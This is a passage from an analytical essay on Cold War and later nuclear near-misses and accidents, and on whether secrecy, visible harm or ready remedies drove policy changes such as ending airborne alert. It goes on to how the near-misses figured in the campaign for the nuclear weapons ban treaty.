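An engineer then opens the weapon and finds that exactly three barriers failed. Any of the four could have been the one that held, so the probabilities are:

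- Sound design: 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99 = 0.00000396
- Unsound design: 4 × 0.5³ × 0.5 = 0.25

The second is about 63,000 times the first. Someone who had been 99.9 per cent sure that the design was sound should now put the odds that it is unsound at about 63 to 1. The same accident gives the engineer reason to be alarmed, but not the public.

The answer changes a great deal if one cause can defeat several barriers at once, as the bomber's break-up did at Goldsboro. Suppose that in some accidents such a cause disables the same three barriers, however well made they are, leaving only the fourth.

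| How often the shared cause operates | What "exactly three failed" suggests about the barriers | Chance of an explosion per accident if the barriers are good |
|---|---|---|
| Never | Bad, by 63,000 to 1 | 1 in 100 million |
| In 1 accident in 100 | Bad, by about 25 to 1 | About 1 in 10,000 |
| In every accident | Good, by about 2 to 1 | 1 in 100 |

In the last row, the first three barriers were bound to fail, so their failures reveal nothing about quality. The only evidence is that the fourth barrier held, which has a probability of 0.99 if it is good and 0.5 if it is bad. Bickelman saw Weapon 1 in much this way, and on these assumptions he would have been right to think better of the arm/safe switch. But Jones was worried about the weapon as a whole, which would still be a million times more likely to explode than anyone would calculate by multiplying the odds of failure for four separate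 barriers.

### Organisations that report on themselves

Sagan argues in *The Limits of Safety* that the people who know most about a close call often have something to lose from an honest account of it. Operators may expect punishment for reporting one, and their commanders may expect blame, so reports lose details as they move up the chain of command. Secrecy then keeps other units from learning even what the reports contain. Since nobody was hurt and the facts allow a favourable reading, the organisation can adopt that reading without lying outright or misjudging probabilities.

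Sagan built on the sociologist Charles Perrow and added the politics of blame. Perrow had argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies are so complex, and leave so little time to correct a mistake, that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually. Extra safeguards did not much reassure Sagan, because they complicate a system and can introduce new ways for it to fail.

One of Sagan's best examples comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On 28 October 1962, radar operators in New Jersey told NORAD that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. They were running a test tape of a simulated attack when a satellite came into view, and they confused the two. Seventeen years later, test data appeared on NORAD's live screens again. The faults were not identical, but NORAD had not learned to keep tests separate from real warnings. The Soviet investigators who reprimanded Petrov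 over his log also fit Sagan's account, if Petrov was right about their motives.

Sagan's main opponents were researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts. They had studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people ran dangerous equipment for years with very few serious accidents. They credited leaders who put safety first, overlapping checks, constant training and junior staff with the authority to act. Nuclear forces had many of the same features. In 1994 La Porte replied that Sagan had attacked a straw man. He said the Berkeley group had described how unusually reliable organisations work and had never claimed that good management could rule out accidents.

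The optimists' strongest evidence is that no nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident, and Sagan accepted that this seemed to support them. This record is good evidence about ordinary days, because there have been so many of them, but much weaker evidence about rare events such as an aircraft breaking up or a false alarm during a crisis. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (Mossel and Ohannessian, 2019) proves a general version of this point, that nobody can reliably estimate the probability of outcomes missing from a sample without further assumptions about how rare events are distributed.

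NORAD's quick and thorough repairs in 1980 support the Berkeley view, but Sagan's theory better explains the long delay in fitting older bombs with Sandia's safer design.

### Luck or good safeguards?

Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist at Sciences Po in Paris, thinks luck was essential in some of the known cases. In *The Unbearable Lightness of Luck* (2017), he argues that people overestimate how much control anyone had over past nuclear crises. Some ended well because of something nobody had planned, or even because a procedure failed. He complains that officials and scholars admit that luck mattered in the Cuban missile crisis but then draw lessons from it as if leaders had managed it successfully. He also helped write *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a report from the London institute Chatham House that listed 13 occasions when governments came close to using nuclear weapons.

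Bruno Tertrais of the Foundation for Strategic Research reviewed about three dozen crises and technical incidents in *"On the Brink" – Really?* (2017) and concluded that the world had not come nearly as close to nuclear war as lists of such events suggest. In his view, cautious leaders and effective safeguards are enough to explain why nobody has used a nuclear weapon since 1945.

Much of the disagreement is about whether to count a person's good judgement as a safeguard. Tertrais can say that an officer who doubts a warning is doing the job the system gave him. But it is hard to know whether a different officer, or the same one in a worse week, would have doubted it too. Petrov thought his colleagues would have raised the alarm in his place.

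Tertrais's argument that the safeguards worked is more convincing for the June 1980 alarms, which officers could check against the sensors, and for the Petrov alarm, if Podvig is right about Soviet procedure. Goldsboro is harder to credit to the safeguards, since Weapon 2 was harmless partly because its parachute had failed. If the Soviet fear of November 1983 was real, the gap in Perroots's information, which no government would plan as a safeguard, may have prevented an escalation.

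*What we could learn from the frequency of near-misses*, a post on an online forum, suggests estimating the danger by using the ratio of near-misses to disasters in other fields. This would at least make the assumptions explicit. But a nuclear false alarm may be much further from disaster than a near-collision on a road, and the number of known nuclear incidents depends on what governments have released.

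### Six weeks before TWA 514

Aviation has far more accidents to learn from, yet it too has ignored near-misses until people died. On 1 December 1974, a controller cleared TWA flight 514 for its approach to Dulles Airport, near Washington. The crew thought this meant they could descend to 1,800 feet immediately, while the controller expected them to stay clear of the hills on their own. The aircraft hit a ridge in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

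Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the way to the same airport and narrowly missed the ridge. United warned its own pilots, but according to AOPA, an association of American aircraft owners and pilots, the warning did not go to other airlines, and TWA's crew lacked information they needed. United had treated the near-miss as a danger rather than a success, so psychology alone cannot explain the failure.

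Tinsley (2023), in *Lessons learned in blood*, argues that near-misses come before many, perhaps most, man-made disasters. Tinsley blames bad leadership for some of the failures to learn from these warnings, but thinks more basic psychology also contributes.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a national reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System instead. Pilots, controllers and others send in accounts of what went wrong, and NASA removes the names, looks for patterns and issues warnings. The FAA waives penalties for most unintentional violations if the person reports within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

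The system tackles two of the problems Sagan described, fear of blame and the failure to share information. It also reveals dangers that accident counts miss. AOPA's *It's a jungle out there* notes that mid-air collisions happen only a few times a year, while the NASA reports show that close calls are "disturbingly common". AOPA credits the system with hundreds of safety improvements. The system's share of the fall in fatal accidents is hard to measure, because after the TWA crash the FAA also required large airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground.

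Collecting reports does not guarantee that anyone will act on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. According to ThinkReliability's *Near Misses are Crystal Balls*, investigators then found in existing records that helicopters and airliners had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 cases they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA had access to these records before the crash but had left the helicopter route open.

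## Was it secrecy or the absence of visible harm?

Some nuclear accidents prompted quick changes, much as the FAA closed the helicopter route near Reagan National Airport soon after the midair collision there. After a B-52 scattered plutonium over Greenland in 1968, the United States stopped flying nuclear-armed bombers on patrol. It had not done so after Goldsboro seven years earlier. One possible explanation is that people outside the Air Force could see the damage in Greenland, but missiles had also made the bombers less important by then. Some other events changed nuclear policy even though they hurt almost nobody.

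### Palomares

On 17 January 1966 a B-52 from Seymour Johnson, the same base as the Goldsboro bomber, approached its tanker slightly too fast off southern Spain. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Perils of Chrome Dome* (2011), the refuelling boom struck the bomber's frame and the left wing snapped off. Seven of the eleven airmen on the two aircraft died. Three of the bomber's four hydrogen bombs fell around the village of Palomares, one near the beach, one in a tomato field and one near the cemetery. The conventional explosive went off in two of them according to the Pentagon, or in all three according to the National Security Archive. There was no nuclear explosion, but plutonium spread over the fields. The fourth bomb fell into the sea, and the US Navy needed more than 30 ships and 80 days to recover it.

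The US government would neither confirm nor deny where it kept nuclear weapons abroad, and Francisco Franco's government had asked it to avoid discussing the nuclear side of the accident. This was difficult because reporters could see a fleet searching the seabed, and Air Force press officers eventually acknowledged that "the thing that is not a bomb" was still missing. In March, the US ambassador and a Spanish minister swam for the cameras to show that the water was safe. When the bomb came up in April, sailors taped over its serial number on the orders of Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, before press photographers took pictures of it.

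Spain was a dictatorship with a censored press, so the villagers had little political power. They were reluctant even to file claims for damages, and the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in Spain to the Department of State* describes Spanish officials negotiating with the Americans over the wording of the forms. But Washington wanted the right to fly over Spain, and Franco's government withdrew it from aircraft carrying nuclear weapons. Unredacted's *Nuclear Weapons Accidents Simply a Fact of Life* (2013), which introduces a State Department history of the accident, reports that Spain later called restoring the flights "out of the question". Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that fences still enclosed about 100 acres of presumably contaminated land more than four decades after the crash.

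The United States lost a route but kept its armed bombers in the air elsewhere.

### Thule and the end of airborne alert

Two years later, on 21 January 1968, another B-52 was circling over Thule, an American base in Greenland with a radar for detecting Soviet missiles. If the base stopped communicating, the crew were to find out whether its equipment had failed or it had been bombed. Seat cushions stowed too close to a heat source caught fire. Six of the seven men aboard survived. The aircraft hit the sea ice seven and a half miles from the base, and the conventional explosives in all four of its hydrogen bombs went off.

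The Pentagon announced the next day that the bomber had carried nuclear weapons, according to an *Editorial Note* in the State Department's official record of the Johnson years. Greenland belonged to Denmark, which did not allow nuclear weapons on its territory and was about to hold a general election. The Danish foreign minister and prime minister declared that day that aircraft carrying nuclear weapons could not fly over Greenland.

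After a US bomber crashed near Thule, Greenland, the US embassy in Copenhagen urged Washington to stress that the plane had been "diverted" there. This became the official story, according to Nukestrat's *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland*, but declassified documents later proved it false. The bomber had been flying directly above the base on a top-secret mission, according to the Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Deployments Disclosed*. The US and Danish governments could therefore hide the bomber's mission, but not the crash.

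Denmark insisted that the Americans take the contaminated ice home. The National Security Archive's *The United States and Greenland* (2025) quotes a Danish official telling them not to "dump your garbage in someone else's doorway". About 700 people worked on the clean-up, which removed 237,000 cubic feet of snow, ice and water. The last containers left in September. A team of American and Danish officials concluded that the radioactivity was "not a hazard to people or biological species", while the National Security Archive calls the crash an environmental catastrophe. Whatever the danger, Danish voters could see that American bombs had contaminated Greenland.

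Four months of talks followed. The State Department assured Denmark that the United States would not store nuclear weapons in Greenland or fly them over the island without Danish consent, according to the Nautilus Institute's *Denmark FOIA Documents*. The agreement was secret and made an exception for a defence emergency.

The day after the crash, Strategic Air Command (SAC) ordered the nuclear weapons off its airborne alert aircraft without waiting for the talks.

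Senior defence officials had been trying for several years to end the flights, and Unredacted concludes that Thule finally gave them the opportunity. Their reasons had little to do with accidents. McNamara proposed cutting the flights in 1966 because missiles could do the bombers' job, the new warning radars were fully working, and the cut would save $123 million a year. He was already shrinking the whole bomber force. In 1965, before either crash, he planned to cut the number of B-52s from about 600 to 255 by mid-1970, according to Poole's (2012) *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1965-1968*. Time's *Defense Strategic Realignment* reported that the number of long-range missiles would meanwhile grow from 1,238 to 1,710. In the spring of 1966 SAC's commander reported that the missiles' reliability had risen from 35 to 64 per cent in a little over two years.

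McNamara also proposed saving money by keeping fewer bombers on ground alert. *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson* recommended 43 per cent instead of the 53 per cent the Joint Chiefs wanted.

SAC and the Joint Chiefs resisted the cut in airborne alert, and McNamara settled for four armed bombers in the air at a time instead of twelve. Air & Space Forces Magazine dates this reduction to before Palomares, but other accounts date it to later in 1966. If the magazine is right, Palomares did not even cause the reduction.

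Cost and missiles explain why the United States could do without airborne alert, but not why it gave it up on 22 January 1968. McNamara had made the same case two years earlier and got only a compromise, and neither the budget nor the missiles changed overnight. After the crash, the generals could no longer defend the flights. Without it, the flights would probably have continued, perhaps for a few years, until the cost argument prevailed.

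The decision was not binding either. In October 1969 President Nixon secretly sent armed B-52s back into the air for several days, hoping to pressure Moscow over the Vietnam War.

Three earlier crashes are a useful comparison because they involved the same type of aircraft on the same kind of duty. The first was at Goldsboro. In March 1961, another B-52 ran short of fuel and crashed near Yuba City, California, and in January 1964 a third lost its tail in a storm over western Maryland while flying home. Each carried two hydrogen bombs. The Air Force strengthened the B-52's structure after Goldsboro, but it continued airborne alert after all three crashes, none of which contaminated a foreign country.

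That comparison can't separate the effect of contamination from the effect of being on foreign soil, since Palomares and Thule involved both. An earlier accident suggests that even the two together were not enough. In 1958 a bomber carrying a nuclear weapon burned at an American base in Sidi Slimane, Morocco, and SAC had to tear up part of the contaminated runway. The damage was on the base, where Moroccans could not easily see it, and SAC expanded airborne alert over the next few years.

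### Damascus

On the evening of 18 September 1980 an airman working on a Titan II missile near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy socket. It fell down the silo and punctured a fuel tank. More than eight hours later the missile exploded, killing one airman, injuring 21 others and throwing a nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. The warhead landed a short distance away without leaking radioactive material. Local reporters followed the leak through the night, but the Air Force would not confirm that there was a warhead.

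In October 1981 the Reagan administration announced that it would retire the Titan II, and the last one left service in 1987. The explosion made the missile harder to justify, but it had been a candidate for retirement for 15 years. Poole records that in 1966 the Joint Chiefs asked McNamara to delay retiring it, and he agreed to keep it until 1975. By 1980 the Titans were old, their liquid fuel was dangerous to handle, and they made up only about 5 per cent of American land-based missiles. Reagan gave them up as part of a programme that bought newer missiles and bombers.

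The Air Force had kept the Titan II after a much deadlier accident. In August 1965 a fire in another Arkansas silo, near Searcy, killed 53 workers who were modifying it. The missile was not carrying its warhead, so the public had less reason to think of the fire as a nuclear accident. The missile was also only two years old, and the Air Force did not want to lose it.

A Minuteman missile also had an accident in December 1964, when its warhead fell about 75 feet to the floor of its silo in South Dakota, according to a report published by the National Security Archive. The Minuteman was becoming the core of the American missile force, so probably no accident short of a nuclear explosion would have led the Air Force to retire it.

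### Cuba and Hawaii

The Cuban missile crisis led to more new policy than any of these accidents. American officials learned on 16 October 1962 that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy told the country on television six days later. For the next week millions of people thought they might soon die. Enemy fire killed one American, the pilot of a reconnaissance aircraft.

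In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. During the crisis their messages had taken hours to arrive, and Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had his final reply read out on Moscow radio to save time. In August the two governments and Britain signed the partial test ban treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests everywhere except underground.

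Diplomats had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, largely because people were afraid of radioactive fallout, a real harm that was unrelated to the Cuban missile crisis. The crisis left Kennedy and Khrushchev frightened by their own actions and eager to show that they could agree on something.

The crisis did not make American forces any less ready. SAC had increased airborne alert to as many as 75 flights a day, and since no serious accident followed, Kennedy gave its commander a flight safety award that December. The public knew nothing of several near-misses during the crisis, such as the test tape that radar operators mistook for a missile from Cuba and the Soviet submarine whose captain considered firing a nuclear torpedo. The open confrontation between the two governments focused public attention, and the hidden incidents had no more public effect than Petrov's alarm did.

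In Hawaii the warning was public. At 8.07 on the morning of 13 January 2018, phones across the state displayed an alert about an incoming ballistic missile, with the words "This is not a drill". An employee of the state's emergency management agency had mistaken an exercise for a real attack. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones. In that time, parents said goodbye to their children and at least one family climbed into a storm drain.

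The head of the agency resigned within weeks. Hawaii began requiring two people to approve an alert and prepared a cancellation message in advance, and in 2019 Congress gave the federal government the main authority to issue missile alerts. Nuclear policy did not change. Less than three weeks after the alert, the Trump administration's Nuclear Posture Review rejected taking land-based missiles off high readiness.

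This episode is limited evidence of whether a public scare can change nuclear posture. No sensor had reported a missile, and military commanders knew within minutes that the alert was false. People demanded that officials fix the alert system because that was what had failed. The NORAD alarms of 1979 and 1980 are a better test because the fault was in the warning system a president would have relied on when deciding whether to launch.

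The SRAM-A, a short-range missile, had not hurt anyone either when the Pentagon took it off its alert bombers in 1990. No one was hurt in August 2007 when an Air Force crew unknowingly flew six nuclear-armed cruise missiles from Minot in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana, where they sat unguarded for hours. The press reported the mistake within a week, and the National Security Archive notes that it eventually led to a major shake-up of the Air Force's leadership. The Pentagon's discovery in 2008 that it had mistakenly shipped fuses for nuclear missiles to Taiwan also contributed to the shake-up.

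### The cases compared

The table also includes one Soviet disaster because it is the clearest example of severe harm that a government kept secret. In September 1957 a tank of nuclear waste exploded at the Mayak plutonium plant in the Urals, and the authorities moved more than 10,000 people out of the contaminated area.

| Case | When insiders knew | When the public knew | Visible harm | Who was affected | Was a remedy ready? | What changed |
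|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayak, 1957 | At once | 1976 from an exile, 1989 officially | Severe contamination | Soviet villagers | Unclear | No known public policy |
| Goldsboro, 1961 | Within weeks | The crash at once, the danger from 1962 to 2013 | Three deaths, wreckage | The crew, local farmers | Yes for the lanyards, no for airborne alert | Lanyards removed |
| Cuba, 1962 | 16 October | 22 October | Few deaths, mass fear | Most of the world | Yes | Hotline, partial test ban |
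| Searcy, 1965 | At once | At once | 53 deaths | Workers and families | No | No nuclear policy |
| Palomares, 1966 | At once | Within days | Seven deaths, plutonium | Crews, Spanish villagers | Yes | Spain barred nuclear flights |
| Thule, 1968 | At once | Next day | One death, plutonium | The crew, Greenland, Denmark | Yes | Armed airborne alert ended |
| NORAD, 1979-80 | Within minutes | Mostly within days | None | Command posts and bomber crews | Yes for the computers, disputed for launch on warning | Computer repairs, a push for command reforms |
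| Damascus, 1980 | At once | Same night | One death, a destroyed silo | Airmen, nearby residents | Yes | Titan II retired |
| Petrov, 1983 | Within minutes | 1993 to 1999 | None | Officers on duty | Yes for the software | Technical repairs |
| Able Archer, 1983 | In part at the time, reassessed by 1990 | Briefly in 1984, then 1988 | None | Forces on alert | Yes, negotiation | Possibly Reagan's approach to Moscow |
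| SRAM-A, 1974-90 | 1974 | May 1990 | None | Nobody | Yes | Missile taken off alert bombers |
| Minot, 2007 | Next day | Within a week | None | Nobody | Yes for procedures | Leaders replaced |
| Hawaii, 2018 | Within minutes | At once | Fear | People across Hawaii | Yes | Alert procedures |

A factor is necessary if policy never changed without it, and sufficient if policy always changed when it was present. Policy here means which weapons a country keeps, where it keeps them, how ready they are, and what it agrees with other governments. It doesn't include new parts and procedures. By this definition, policy changed after Cuba, Palomares, Thule, Damascus and the SRAM-A disclosures, and possibly after Able Archer.

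Public knowledge of a near-miss was not enough to change policy. Americans read about the NORAD alarms within days, and people across Hawaii received the false missile alert, but missiles stayed as ready to launch as before. If the Soviet alert during Able Archer did influence Reagan, then a president can change policy over an event that voters have never heard of. In every other case where policy changed, the public knew about the event.

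Secrecy can prevent a public reckoning, since people can't campaign about an event they haven't heard of, but it doesn't follow that disclosure would have produced one. Secrecy may do more damage inside government. Blair (2014), the former missile officer who criticised high alert, argued in a review of Schlosser's book that secrecy hid nuclear risks even from presidents and defence secretaries, who might have acted on them. The Thule flights support this argument, because SAC kept one bomber watching the base without telling civilian officials in Washington. But officials who knew of Sandia's warnings about the SRAM-A left the missile on alert for years, which is evidence against it.

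Visible harm was neither necessary nor sufficient to change nuclear policy. The hotline and the SRAM-A decision came with little or no visible harm, while the 53 deaths at Searcy and the three at Goldsboro had no such effect. Visible harm still seems to help, mainly because it gives people outside the organisation a reason to complain and evidence to support them. It helped Denmark, which could create difficulties over an important base. The villagers near Mayak had seen the harm themselves, but it did not help them because they had no free press and no real vote.

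Visible harm also makes an event harder to hide, so secrecy and the absence of harm overlap as explanations. The Soviet military could keep Petrov's alarm secret largely because it caused no visible damage. If the false alarm had started a fire in a Soviet town, some version of the story would probably have reached the West within weeks.

**A ready remedy** was available whenever policy changed, so it may be necessary, but it was not sufficient, given how long Sandia's safer design went unused. Powerful officials also have to be willing to adopt the remedy. McNamara already wanted to end airborne alert, the Titan II was due for replacement, and both Kennedy and Khrushchev wanted a test ban. Launch on warning has long had critics too. Colonel Odom, who monitored the false alarms for the White House, advised cancelling the option to launch under attack, partly because the missiles would hit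 "empty Soviet silos", but his superiors ignored him (National Security Archive, 2019). George W. Bush called for taking as many weapons as possible off high alert when he ran for president in 2000, but the Minutemen are still on alert.

The best explanation for these cases is that policy changed when an event was public and influential officials already favoured a remedy. Visible harm made change more likely, especially when it fell on a country that the United States needed. This suggests that fully disclosing the Goldsboro accident in 1961 would not have ended airborne alert. The first Minuteman missiles did not go on alert until late 1962, so the Air Force could still argue that it had nothing to replace the bombers with. The 1980 false alarms were almost fully disclosed, but neither the president nor the Pentagon wanted to give up launch on warning.

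Thirteen cases are too few to prove this, and the most useful ones differ in several ways at once. Between 1961 and 1968 the contamination got worse, the accidents moved abroad and the missile force grew, and any of these changes could have determined the decision on airborne alert. "Remedy ready" is also easier to judge in hindsight, because a policy that a government adopted looks more practical than one it rejected.

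The selection of cases is a bigger problem. Nearly all of them are American, because the United States has released far more records than Russia or China. The table also can't include accidents that a government successfully hid. Several cases are in the table because policy changed afterwards. Air & Space Forces Magazine counts 25 accidents involving the Air Force's nuclear weapons between February 1950 and January 1968, including a 1950 crash in California that killed 19 people. A table of all 25 would make policy change look much rarer.

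## What have late disclosures achieved?

Good evidence about most of the Cold War near-misses came out too late to affect the people and weapons involved. But from 2014, governments that had never owned nuclear weapons used it to show the danger of accidents and mistakes in their campaign for a complete ban. The treaty they negotiated has been in force since January 2021, though no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The near-misses helped the treaty's supporters answer the case for deterrence, but the supporters would probably have won a treaty without this evidence.

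### Oslo, Nayarit and Vienna

The campaign grew out of frustration with the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under it, the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China kept their nuclear weapons but promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith, and the other members promised never to acquire any. The global number of warheads fell by about two-thirds after 1986, but talks on eliminating them never began. Some of the frustrated governments turned to a method that had worked against landmines and cluster bombs. They would talk about what nuclear weapons do to people instead of the balance of power, and ban them even if the countries with the most of them stayed away.

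In March 2013 Norway invited governments to Oslo to hear experts describe the effects of a nuclear explosion. Delegates from 127 countries came, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Conference* (2013), but the five NPT nuclear powers did not. Espen Barth Eide, the Norwegian foreign minister, concluded that probably no state or international body could give survivors adequate help (Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Chair's summary Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons*, 2013). The conference dealt mainly with the effects of an explosion rather than its possible causes.

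Accidents became more prominent at the next meeting, in Nayarit, Mexico, in February 2014. In the chair's summary, *Second Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2014), the Mexican hosts listed "human error" among the dangers to command networks. They warned that accidental or mistaken use becomes more likely as more countries keep more weapons at high readiness. They also called for a legally binding agreement, arguing that in the past weapons "have been eliminated after they have been outlawed".

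The Vienna conference in December 2014 drew 158 states, including the United States and Britain. Reif (2015), in *Nuclear Impact Meeting Is Largest Yet*, noted that it covered more subjects than the first two conferences, including the chance of a nuclear weapon being used by mistake. Austria, the host, wrote in *Vienna Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2014) that the risk was "unacceptable" even if the probability was low, and that many delegations thought it "higher than commonly understood". Neither the Mexican nor the Austrian summary named any near-misses.

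Austria also issued a pledge to work towards closing the "legal gap" on nuclear weapons. It became the Humanitarian Pledge in May 2015 as more states endorsed it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Third Conference on the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons, Vienna 2014*. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which forbids members to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use them. In the preamble, the members say they are mindful of the risk of a detonation "by accident, miscalculation or design". The same phrase appears in a joint statement on humanitarian impact that the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026) reprints.

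### The thirteen cases in *Too Close for Comfort*

The historical evidence behind that phrase is in the Chatham House report *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, April 2014), which the diplomats knew well. Lewis and her colleagues thanked Switzerland and Austria for supporting the project, and Ireland, Mexico and Norway for their cooperation, a list that includes the hosts of all three conferences. They presented the report to an NPT meeting at the United Nations, according to the University of Bristol's *Report reveals 13 'disturbing' nuclear near-misses*. In May Lewis, the lead author, discussed humanitarian impact on a panel with Alexander Kmentt, an Austrian diplomat who helped lead the initiative (VCDNP's *Nuclear Disarmament and the Humanitarian Impact of Nuclear Weapons* (2014)).

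The thirteen cases run from the Cuban missile crisis to the standoff between India and Pakistan in 2001 and 2002. They include the NORAD alarms of November 1979 and June 1980, Petrov's alarm and Able Archer 83. Goldsboro is missing because the report covers cases in which people might have used a weapon through misjudgement, not accidents to the weapons. The count therefore excludes the most widely reported disclosure of the previous year, the Jones memo, although Schlosser was one of the report's reviewers. Some of the thirteen were never secret; newspapers covered the India-Pakistan standoff, for example, as it happened.

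Lewis and colleagues defined risk as probability multiplied by consequence. For the probability, they collected documents, testimony and interviews on each case and asked what had set it off and what had stopped it. They did not calculate a figure. Most of the cases had happened during political tension, and messages had often failed to reach the people who needed them. In several, someone had prevented disaster by using their own judgement, sometimes against orders. Charles Percy, a US senator who was at NORAD during the alarm of November 1979, later testified that the six minutes had seemed like hours and that "panic broke out". (Harold Brown's report to Carter had described officers quickly comparing their screens.)

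*Too Close for Comfort* urged governments to give leaders more time to decide, avoid large exercises in tense periods and adopt no-first-use policies. It also suggested involving more people in nuclear decisions, perhaps through a "nuclear jury". It said that nuclear risk would remain until the weapons were gone, but that it was not intended to undermine current policies. The diplomats, rather than the researchers, used the thirteen cases to argue for a treaty.

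The report attributes the November 1979 alarm to an exercise tape and links it to Brzezinski's night call, but later evidence has cast doubt on both claims. It says in one passage that Petrov reported a false alarm and in another that he decided not to. It also states "with certainty" that the probability of nuclear use had been higher than expected, but gives no expected figure for comparison. A newly disclosed near-miss is a reason to raise one's estimate of the danger, but how much depends on how close the incident came to nuclear use, which Pelopidas and Tertrais disagree about.

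### From close calls to a ban

Nobody at the conferences set out the whole argument in one place, but it goes roughly like this:

1. People came close to using nuclear weapons by mistake several times.
2. Individual judgement or luck prevented it, and neither is certain to do so again.
3. The conditions behind those mistakes still exist, including missiles that crews can launch within minutes.
4. Better equipment cannot remove the danger completely.
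5. A nuclear explosion would overwhelm any relief effort and could harm countries that had no say in the matter.
6. Even a small chance of this is unacceptable.
7. Only eliminating the weapons would end the danger, and a legal ban is a step towards eliminating them.

The claim about equipment matters because NORAD and the Soviet Union had both repaired the faults that caused their false alarms. In *A Limit to Safety*, a paper for the Vienna conference, Borrie (2014) supplied the reasoning behind the claim by applying Perrow's theory of normal accidents to nuclear alert and launch systems. He argued that some risks are built into such technology.

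A yearly chance that looks small can also add up to a large one over decades. If the chance of an explosion is *p* each year, the chance of at least one in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In 1955 a US Army office proposed "acceptable" yearly odds for an accidental detonation in the United States, based on the damage from earthquakes and other natural disasters. According to Lewis and colleagues, who took the figures from Schlosser's book, the office set the odds at 1 in 100,000 for a hydrogen bomb and 1 in 125 for an atomic bomb. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one detonation would be about 0.05 per cent at the first rate and 33 per cent at the second. These odds were limits on what the Army would tolerate, not estimates of the danger.

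The Austrian summary's statement that the risks "increase over time" is ambiguous. It could mean that the total chance of an accident rises with every year that the weapons exist, which by the same arithmetic is true even if each year is as dangerous as the last. It could also mean that the years themselves are getting more dangerous, but Lewis and colleagues thought it impossible to say whether near-misses had become more likely.

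The last step in the argument, from the danger of nuclear weapons to a ban on them, is the hardest to defend. The false alarms are at least as good an argument for taking missiles off high alert, which Austria also recommended. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, cited them in calling on the United States and Russia not to launch nuclear weapons before one has exploded on their soil, to rule out using them first and to extend the two countries' last remaining nuclear arms treaty. A ban makes an accident less likely only if the countries that own the weapons get rid of them. Supporters of a ban can reply that campaigners have been asking for smaller steps since the 1980s and American missiles are still on alert.

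### How much did the near-misses add?

Evidence about the effects of nuclear weapons is a weak argument against deterrence, which is supposed to work because those effects are so terrible. A government can accept everything the experts said at Oslo and still conclude that its weapons are keeping the peace. Near-misses avoid this problem, because an accident or a false alarm could cause an explosion even if every leader was deterred. Austria made this point in its summary, writing that limiting nuclear weapons to deterrence does not "address the risks stemming from accidental use".

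That made the near-misses useful, but there is reason to doubt that they did much to bring about the treaty. The first conference, in Norway, was about the effects of nuclear weapons and took place before the Jones memo or the Chatham House report came out. Mexico's summary mentioned accidents and mistakes two months before the report appeared. Delegates also did not need declassified records to argue that nuclear weapons might be used by accident. In September 1961, eight months after the Goldsboro crash, President Kennedy told the United Nations that humanity lived under a nuclear sword of Damocles that could fall "by accident or miscalculation or by madness".

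Meanwhile, studies published in 2012 and 2013 suggested that smoke from even a limited nuclear war could block enough sunlight to put up to two billion people at risk of starvation. The extreme version of this effect, a nuclear winter, is still controversial. The findings gave countries far from any likely target a direct stake in the subject. A government in Africa or Latin America could explain the importance of a failed harvest to its voters more easily than that of a wrongly formatted NORAD message.

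Frustration probably mattered most. It explains why so many governments were willing to negotiate without the nuclear powers, and the slow pace of disarmament is also a complaint in the treaty's preamble. In Kingdon's terms, the political mood was right and the landmine treaty had provided a model for a solution. The near-misses strengthened the description of a problem these governments already wanted to solve.

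### Objections from nuclear powers and historians

The United States told the Vienna conference that it also wanted a world without nuclear weapons and would work for it through existing agreements such as the NPT. Global Issues' *Nuclear States Face Barrage of Criticism in Vienna* (2014) contrasted this "dry" statement with the pleas of 44 states that spoke of miscalculation, madness and error. Other delegations defended a step-by-step approach, beginning with a full ban on nuclear tests and an end to making bomb material, and insisted that any plan take account of international security.

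The United States, Britain and France were blunter in 2017, announcing on the day the treaty was adopted that they would never join. They argued that nuclear deterrence had helped keep the peace in Europe and north Asia for more than 70 years, and that a ban that ignored the reasons for deterrence would not eliminate a single weapon. The treaty has not eliminated any so far. The near-misses don't disprove the claim that deterrence helped keep the peace, because it may have prevented wars while creating a risk of accidental ones. Choosing between deterrence and a ban requires a reliable estimate of both the danger of war without deterrence and the danger of accidental war with it, which nobody has.

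Supporters of the ban answered that the step-by-step approach had had decades to work. Many also thought a ban could pressure the nuclear powers even without their consent, by making the weapons harder to finance and harder to defend in public.

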